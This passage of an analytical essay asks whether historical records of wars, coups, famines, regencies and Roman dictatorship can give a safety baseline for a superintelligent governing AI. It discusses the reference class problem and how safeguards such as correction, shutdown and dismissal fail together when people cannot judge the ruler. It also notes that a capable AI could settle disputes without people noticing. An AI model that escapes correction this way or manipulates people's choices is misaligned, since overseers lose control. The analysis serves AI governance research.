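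Taylor's limit on hidden harm depends on the baseline's average harm, which is hard to measure for wars even in the old world. Clauset finds that the sizes of wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−1.53). Because the exponent is below 2, the distribution's average is infinite. No war can kill more people than exist, so the true average is finite, but it depends mostly on wars larger than any so far. If no war could exceed the 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War, the formula would give an average of about 300,000 deaths per war. If a war could kill all eight billion people, the average would be about 5.6 million. A new weapon could therefore greatly raise the expected harm of an old policy, such as defending an ally, even if governments chose the policy no more often.

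*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, defined as illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to remove its leader. Almost exactly half succeeded. There were 169 attempts in Africa and 12 in Europe. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s. Only 18 took place from 2003 to 2010, but 12 of those succeeded. Powell announced in August 2026 that forthcoming updates would substantially revise the data.

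Powell and Thyne left out 52 events in which a sitting leader seized extra powers, because they define a coup as an attempt to remove the leader. That is sensible for a study of coups, but a governing AI would already be in office, so these self-coups are a closer parallel to the danger it poses than the 457 coup attempts they counted.

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, a yearly assessment from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, defines a mass killing as one in which a government or other armed group deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians within a year because they belong to a particular group. The project ranked India fourth of 168 countries, with a 7.5 per cent chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities*. The project's *Countries at Risk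 for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* explains that it focuses mainly on new outbreaks, so a mass killing that lasts five years counts once.

The typical form of government also depends on whether one counts countries or people. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies 92 countries as autocracies and 87 as democracies at the end of 2025, but 74 per cent of people live in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005. Much of that increase comes from India. Our World in Data reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the fall. If India were still classified as a democracy, about 44 per cent of people would live in democracies, instead of 26 per cent. A baseline weighted by population would therefore give more probability to autocratic practices, such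 as censorship, than one that weighted every country equally.

### What the records leave out

Researchers have to decide what counts as a state before they can count wars between states. For the years before 1920, the Correlates of War Project required a state to have formal diplomatic relations with both Britain and France. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011*, argue that this rule excluded entire systems of states. They listed 363 states, including 100 new cases, and *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) raised the total to 482. Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, used a rule between these two, which also accepted states that had signed certain treaties with Britain or France.

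Counting more governments as states adds wars to the list. *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002* (Gleditsch, 2004) added wars that the Correlates of War project had left out or classified differently. The project did not publish data on wars between non-state groups until 2010. Under its older rules, a European conquest of a kingdom without the required diplomatic missions was not a war between states, so a designer who looked only at wars between states would underestimate how often strong governments attacked weak ones.

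States that disappeared are a further problem, because they stop adding years to the data. Fazal's book *State Death* (2007) counts 207 states since 1816, of which 66 lost their independence, 50 of them violently. Some earlier societies left little or no writing. To help include them, historians and archaeologists code what they know for Seshat, a databank of societies over roughly the past 10,000 years. In 2019 a team using Seshat reported in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become large and complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues then showed that about three-fifths of the values for such beliefs were missing, and that the team had treated the missing values as evidence that the beliefs were absent. The team retracted the paper in 2021. A designer could make the same mistake by treating a lack of records as evidence that a kingdom had no famines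 or massacres.

Counts of disasters also provide little information about ordinary administration, such as running ports, inspecting wells and paying pensions. Nobody has a list of all government decisions, so nobody can calculate the rate of harm per decision. This affects how safe the baseline looks. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* covers 193 countries from 1990 to 2017 and finds a war in 6.2 per cent of country-years and some armed conflict in 18.9 per cent. If a government made 10,000 significant decisions a year, and a single decision caused each year of war, only about one decision in 160,000 would be so harmful. But at that rate, a governing AI that made a million decisions in a century would still face about six years of war.

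Administration caused some of the worst harm. Tens of millions of people died in China's famine of 1959–1961, largely because officials relied on false harvest reports and took too much grain from villages. Lists of wars and coups don't include the famine, and whether a list of mass killings should include it depends on what officials intended. For a safety estimate, their intentions matter less than the fact that grain quotas, a common policy, led to so many deaths.

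### The reference class problem

On 23 February 1981, armed civil guards stormed the Spanish parliament in a failed coup. Estimates of how likely this was beforehand depend on which countries Spain is compared with. Between 1950 and 2010, there was roughly one coup attempt a year for every twenty states worldwide, but well under one for every hundred in Europe. Spain was also a young democracy whose officers had served a dictator, which made a coup more likely than in Sweden, but too few countries shared that history to give a reliable rate.

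Any event belongs to many classes, and each may give it a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is most obvious for frequentists, who define probability as the share of cases in a class that turn out a certain way. Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that other theories of probability have it as well. For example, a theory that defines probability as a tendency in the physical set-up must specify which features belong to the set-up. A theory that defines it as a person's degree of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent beliefs, but then it gives no guidance on what to believe.

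Hájek resolves this by treating every probability as conditional. There was one probability of a Spanish coup given that Spain was European and another given that it was a young democracy, and they don't contradict each other. This removes the puzzle about which probability is correct, but it leaves a practical problem, which Hájek acknowledges. A Spanish minister deciding whether to double the guard on parliament still has to choose which probability to act on.

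A traditional rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to estimate a probability from the narrowest class of cases with reliable statistics. For a governing AI, that class is still broad. We can estimate the chance of war for countries with a government, or for those with an autocratic one, but history has no cases of a government that is far more intelligent than its people and doesn't need their work.

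Statisticians often avoid choosing a single class by building a model that weighs many characteristics at once. The Early Warning Project uses thirty, including infant mortality, past coup attempts and deaths in battle. This works reasonably well for countries within the range of past experience. But a rich society under a governing AI might have almost no infant deaths, coups or battles, and such a model could rate it among the safest places. Low infant mortality has been associated with safety partly because it indicates a prosperous state with a capable administration. The old data can't show whether it would still indicate safety under a ruler that could kill without soldiers.

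### Five conditions for a comparable case

Any two periods resemble each other in some way, so it helps to choose the conditions for comparison before looking for cases. Five conditions affect whether old policies would stay safe: whether the economy needs human labour, how fast things change, how many persons there are and of what kind, how much destruction a small group can cause, and how far the ruler's abilities exceed those of the ruled.

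| Case | Human labour | Pace | Persons | Destructive power | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society under a superintelligent governing AI | Perhaps not needed | Perhaps a century's change in a decade | Perhaps copied minds | Perhaps beyond nuclear weapons | Enormous |
| Agricultural revolution | More needed | Thousands of years | Humans | Low | Small |
| Industrial revolution | More needed | Decades | Humans | Rising | Small |
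| Constitutional foundings | Needed | Months or years | Humans, many excluded | Varied | Small |
| Regencies | Needed | Years | Humans | Varied | Large between regent and child |
| Germany and Japan after 1945 | Needed | Years | Humans | Nuclear | Small, with a large gap in power |

The agricultural revolution changed human life more deeply than any other case in the table. But it began before states existed, so there is no public policy to copy. It was also so slow that nobody living through it would have noticed most of the change.

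The industrial revolution provides far better evidence, some of it discouraging. Robert Allen, an economic historian, estimates that between 1780 and 1840 output per British worker rose by 46 per cent but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages later caught up, and workers won the vote, schools and pensions. Factories needed more and more workers while this was happening, so the case is a limited precedent for keeping old institutions and reforming them gradually. It can't show whether that approach would succeed in an economy that needed fewer workers.

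Constitutional foundings are a good match in a different respect, because the founders set up an authority meant to last while uncertain about the future. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates a constitution's life expectancy at about 19 years, which is a useful warning against giving an AI permanent powers on the first attempt. When a human constitution fails, however, people can usually write another, because the officials who benefited from the old one are no cleverer than everyone else and can't block a replacement forever.

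A regent governs for a monarch who is too young to rule, so there is a real gap in ability between them. Philippe of Orléans governed France for Louis XV from 1715 and handed over power in 1723. Richard of Gloucester became protector of the twelve-year-old Edward V in 1483 and took the throne himself within three months. In both cases, other adults could understand what the regent was doing and were strong enough to resist. The child was also growing up, so the gap was closing by itself. Neither condition would hold for people governed by a superintelligence.

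The occupations of Germany and Japan are the most hopeful cases, but they are misleading on their own. Foreign powers with overwhelming force rewrote the institutions of both defeated countries and then gave power back. American officials drafted Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946, and the Japanese have never amended it. David Edelstein, in *Occupational Hazards* (2004), judges that most military occupations since 1815 failed, and attributes the successes largely to a shared outside threat. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan as allies against the Soviet Union, so it needed them to be prosperous and willing. A superintelligent ruler might not need the people it governs to be either.

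None of these cases meets more than two of the five conditions. Colonial contact involved a large gap in power, and rentier states need taxpayers somewhat less.

### A test on six dimensions

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of good government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable mental abilities. To test this, he draws six requirements from political theory and AI safety, applies each to an existing institution, and then applies all six to a superintelligent authority.

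| Requirement | Existing institution | Result there | Superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people have reasons to accept its authority | A secret formula used in Wisconsin to predict reoffending | Partial failure; judges may use it only as advice | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability: it must explain itself and face penalties | Central banks | Largely met | Depends on technical progress |
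| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Met while other Romans could enforce it | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination: people can contest its decisions | European Commission | Partly met | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower levels can't | National parliaments' right to object to EU laws | Weak, since objections don't bind | Fails; better design might help |
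| Resilience: its failure doesn't bring down everything else | Financial regulation after 2008 | Improved, but not enough | Fails; better design might help |

The superintelligent authority in the test has a limited task, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job. A governing AI with authority over all policy would presumably do worse.

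His most useful finding is that the safeguards can fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else. If nobody can understand or evaluate a superintelligence's decisions, its explanations, the questioning and the threat of dismissal all stop working at once. Three safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time will all fail together in one case in a thousand if they are independent, but perhaps in one case in ten if they all depend on the same human ability to judge the ruler. A historical baseline contains many policies that were safe because several independent people could stop them, so their records would overstate how safe they would be under a superintelligence.

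Rost considers the objection that his test guarantees failure, since he judges an entity beyond human understanding by theories that require understanding. He replies that the six requirements gave varied results for human institutions, so not everything fails them. This reply is only partly convincing because he applies each requirement to a different institution, which doesn't show whether a central bank would meet all six or how often ordinary governments fail several at once. The verdict on legitimacy also depends on whether people could never follow the AI's reasoning or only lack the tools to do so. Rost accepts that if better tools would be enough, the failure becomes a technical problem. Several superintelligences that checked one another might do better on resilience and non-domination, but he leaves that case for separate study.

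### Whether a broad class is enough

Some writers think history already contains comparable cases if one looks broadly enough. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists seven great changes, including the invention of writing, the Black Death, the industrial revolution and nuclear weapons. He argues that none was a true singularity, a break that put events permanently beyond government control, because new norms and institutions eventually made each one governable. He concludes that AI's typical effects will probably be governable, but its rare worst effects may not be.

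The class is real, but it supports only weak conclusions. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. "Eventually" also allows for any amount of delay. One of the seven is the exchange of crops, animals and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages. Makrehchi says that states and markets absorbed it, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive it. Because the list includes only transitions that civilisation survived, it would show a perfect record even if failure had been likely.

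Widening the class further makes the problem worse. Every possible future belongs to the class of "societies whose circumstances changed", which includes Meiji Japan and Easter Island. An average over such a class would be a reasonable starting point for someone who knew nothing else, but the designers of a governing AI would know that several important conditions in their own society differed from those in nearly every member of the class.

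Makrehchi's better suggestion is to use different comparisons for different questions. He compares AI's catastrophic risks to those of nuclear technology, its effects on work to those of the industrial revolution, and its spread to that of personal computers and the internet. This approach also suits a historical baseline, since designers could take rules on dangerous materials from one set of cases and rules on retraining from another. But it assumes that these policy areas don't interact much. For instance, retraining schemes that worked in democracies might not work if AI had also made voters easy to manipulate.

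### The dispute over the outside view

Forecasters have argued about such comparisons for years. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a team writing a school textbook that expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that similar teams had taken seven to ten years and that about 40 per cent had never finished, and the book ended up taking eight years. Kahneman called forecasting from comparable cases the outside view, and forecasting from the details of one's own case the inside view. The outside view is often more accurate for projects such as railways and textbooks, where there are many similar cases and people tend to be too optimistic about their own.

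Robin Hanson's *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) treats farming and industry as two earlier jumps in the rate of economic growth and applies the pattern to AI. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years with industry, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then 67-fold. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who debated Hanson that year, objected that a machine able to redesign itself was unlike any of the supposedly comparable cases. He also complained that people choose whichever set of cases gives the answer they want and then refuse to discuss the details.

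Both positions have merit. Hanson's method stops people from inventing a detailed story and believing it because it is detailed. But his reference class has two members, and he had to choose to classify them as growth transitions rather than, say, new sources of energy. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, describes several outside views. Some forecasters extrapolate from long-run economic growth, others from the delays that new technologies usually meet, and others from the poor record of past predictions about AI. The first approach can make explosive growth seem plausible, while the second suggests a long wait.

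Experts have the same dispute about how fast AI will spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes two sides. One points out that electricity took decades to raise productivity. The other accepts that history but says it may not apply to systems that can adapt themselves to a workplace and solve their own adoption problems. More data on electricity wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about whether electricity is a comparable case.

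Weather forecasters can choose between methods by checking thousands of past forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that too few forecasts about advanced AI have been resolved to do the same. The answers also depend heavily on the question. In one large survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend using forecasts to construct scenarios, as military planners do, and preparing for several of them. A governing AI's designers could use reference classes in the same way, by asking how a policy would work if the future resembled the industrial revolution or a failed regency. They could easily reject a policy that failed in several cases, though success in every case would still leave a policy untested under other conditions.

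### Past procedures for new situations

Governments have often faced situations they had no policy for, and they responded by declaring emergencies, calling constitutional conventions, appointing commissions or pausing an activity until they knew more. Even if past policies don't cover digital voters or superintelligent rulers, one could argue that these procedures do. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who study emergency law, find that about nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, so a historical baseline would include such provisions.

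A successful example is the handling of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safeguards, and the NIH issued guidelines in 1976. Nobody had a policy for engineered organisms at the start, but stopping, consulting and then resuming under rules worked well. This approach depended on there being few laboratories, work that could be delayed for two years, and scientists who understood the risk about as well as anyone could.

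Rome's dictatorship is a closer comparison for a governing AI. In an emergency, the Romans could give one man sweeping powers for up to six months, provided he preserved the constitution. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, won his war and resigned after sixteen days. Rost attributes the system's success to three conditions: the dictator's advantage over others was limited, his community expected him to step down, and he would suffer if he refused. The procedure failed once these conditions were gone. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, backed by his own army, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

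Procedures therefore have hidden conditions too, but they depend on fewer facts about the world than policies do. A time limit can apply to a war, an epidemic or a new kind of mind, whereas a wage supplement makes sense only where people work for wages. Procedures are therefore more likely to remain useful, provided that someone can enforce them. The main threat is the gap in ability. The pace of change is another, since a six-month limit offers little protection if the dictator can do permanent harm in a week.

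A quantilizer could also discard procedures that protect people, such as a pause or a constitutional convention, because they rarely raise this year's income. It would discard the office that watches for new diseases for the same reason. Designers would have to impose these procedures as fixed limits on every choice, separate from the list that the AI ranks. They would also need statistics on how often emergency powers ended on time, which are harder to compile than a list of constitutions that provide for such powers. They could start with the 52 self-coups that Powell and Thyne set aside.

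### What people would decide after long thought

Another way to fill a gap in the record is to predict what people would decide if they had much more time, information and patience than real governments have. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, described one in 2012 in which an AI's goal is whatever a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time with enormous computing power. For digital voters, the AI would estimate what a fair-minded assembly would recommend after, say, a hundred years of study, rather than look for a past law.

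This has a clear advantage over copying past officials. An imitator of the cabinets of 1900 would predict that they would deny women the vote, whereas people who thought about it long enough might well have reached a better answer. It also separates people's values from their circumstances, which a baseline for new conditions needs to do.

Nobody has observed a hundred years of calm deliberation, but there are records of shorter efforts. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly chosen people and a chair, spent five weekends on abortion. In 2017, 64 per cent of its members voted to allow it without restriction as to reason, and in 2018, 66 per cent of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. India's Constituent Assembly took almost three years to write a constitution. Researchers could now test whether a model can predict the conclusions of such assemblies before they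 meet. Success would be meaningful, but the model would still have to extrapolate from a few weekends or years to a century.

The reference class problem also applies to the imagined assembly, because somebody has to choose its members, what they read, who may argue with them and whether copied minds take part. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), argues that different ways of idealising a person may lead to different conclusions, with no fact to determine which is correct. If an assembly of today's voters would exclude digital minds and a mixed assembly would include them, predicting the outcome only moves the political dispute to the choice of assembly. A very capable AI could settle the dispute by making that choice, and people might be unable to tell that it had.

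Trainers cannot check a model's predictions about imaginary people against what happens, as they can when it predicts what a minister will do tomorrow. An AI that can ask real officials for help avoids this problem, although they may have no better idea than the AI does. The two methods work best together, with the imagined assembly supplying arguments and real people deciding which are good.

### Whether no class covers the case

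The remaining position is that no past case is close enough to serve as a comparison. The table of conditions supports this, and so does arithmetic. If each of the five conditions had been unusual in one past society out of twenty, independently of the others, all five would have been unusual together in about one society in 3.2 million. The longest list of states since 1816 has 482. Some of the conditions, such as an economy that needs no human labour, have never occurred.

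A past case can be useful evidence without matching a governing AI's situation on every condition, though people who point out the mismatches sometimes overlook this. Rentier states, such as oil exporters, are evidence about rulers who need fewer taxpayers, and regencies are evidence about rulers whose subjects can't yet judge them. But neither shows how these conditions combine. A regent who needed no soldiers might behave much worse than the separate evidence from regencies and oil states suggests, because each had safeguards that the other lacked.

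The position also gives a government no guidance on what to do. Ministers still have to set a tax rate and decide who may vote, and an AI told that no class applies will fall back on some default, which may be an old policy chosen without much thought. The view is most useful as a limit on confidence. If statistics put the chance of disaster from a policy at one in a thousand, but there is even a 5 per cent chance that they come from the wrong class, they can't justify treating the real chance as close to one in a thousand. If the chance of disaster is one in five when the class is wrong, the total chance is about 1.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the class is wrong.
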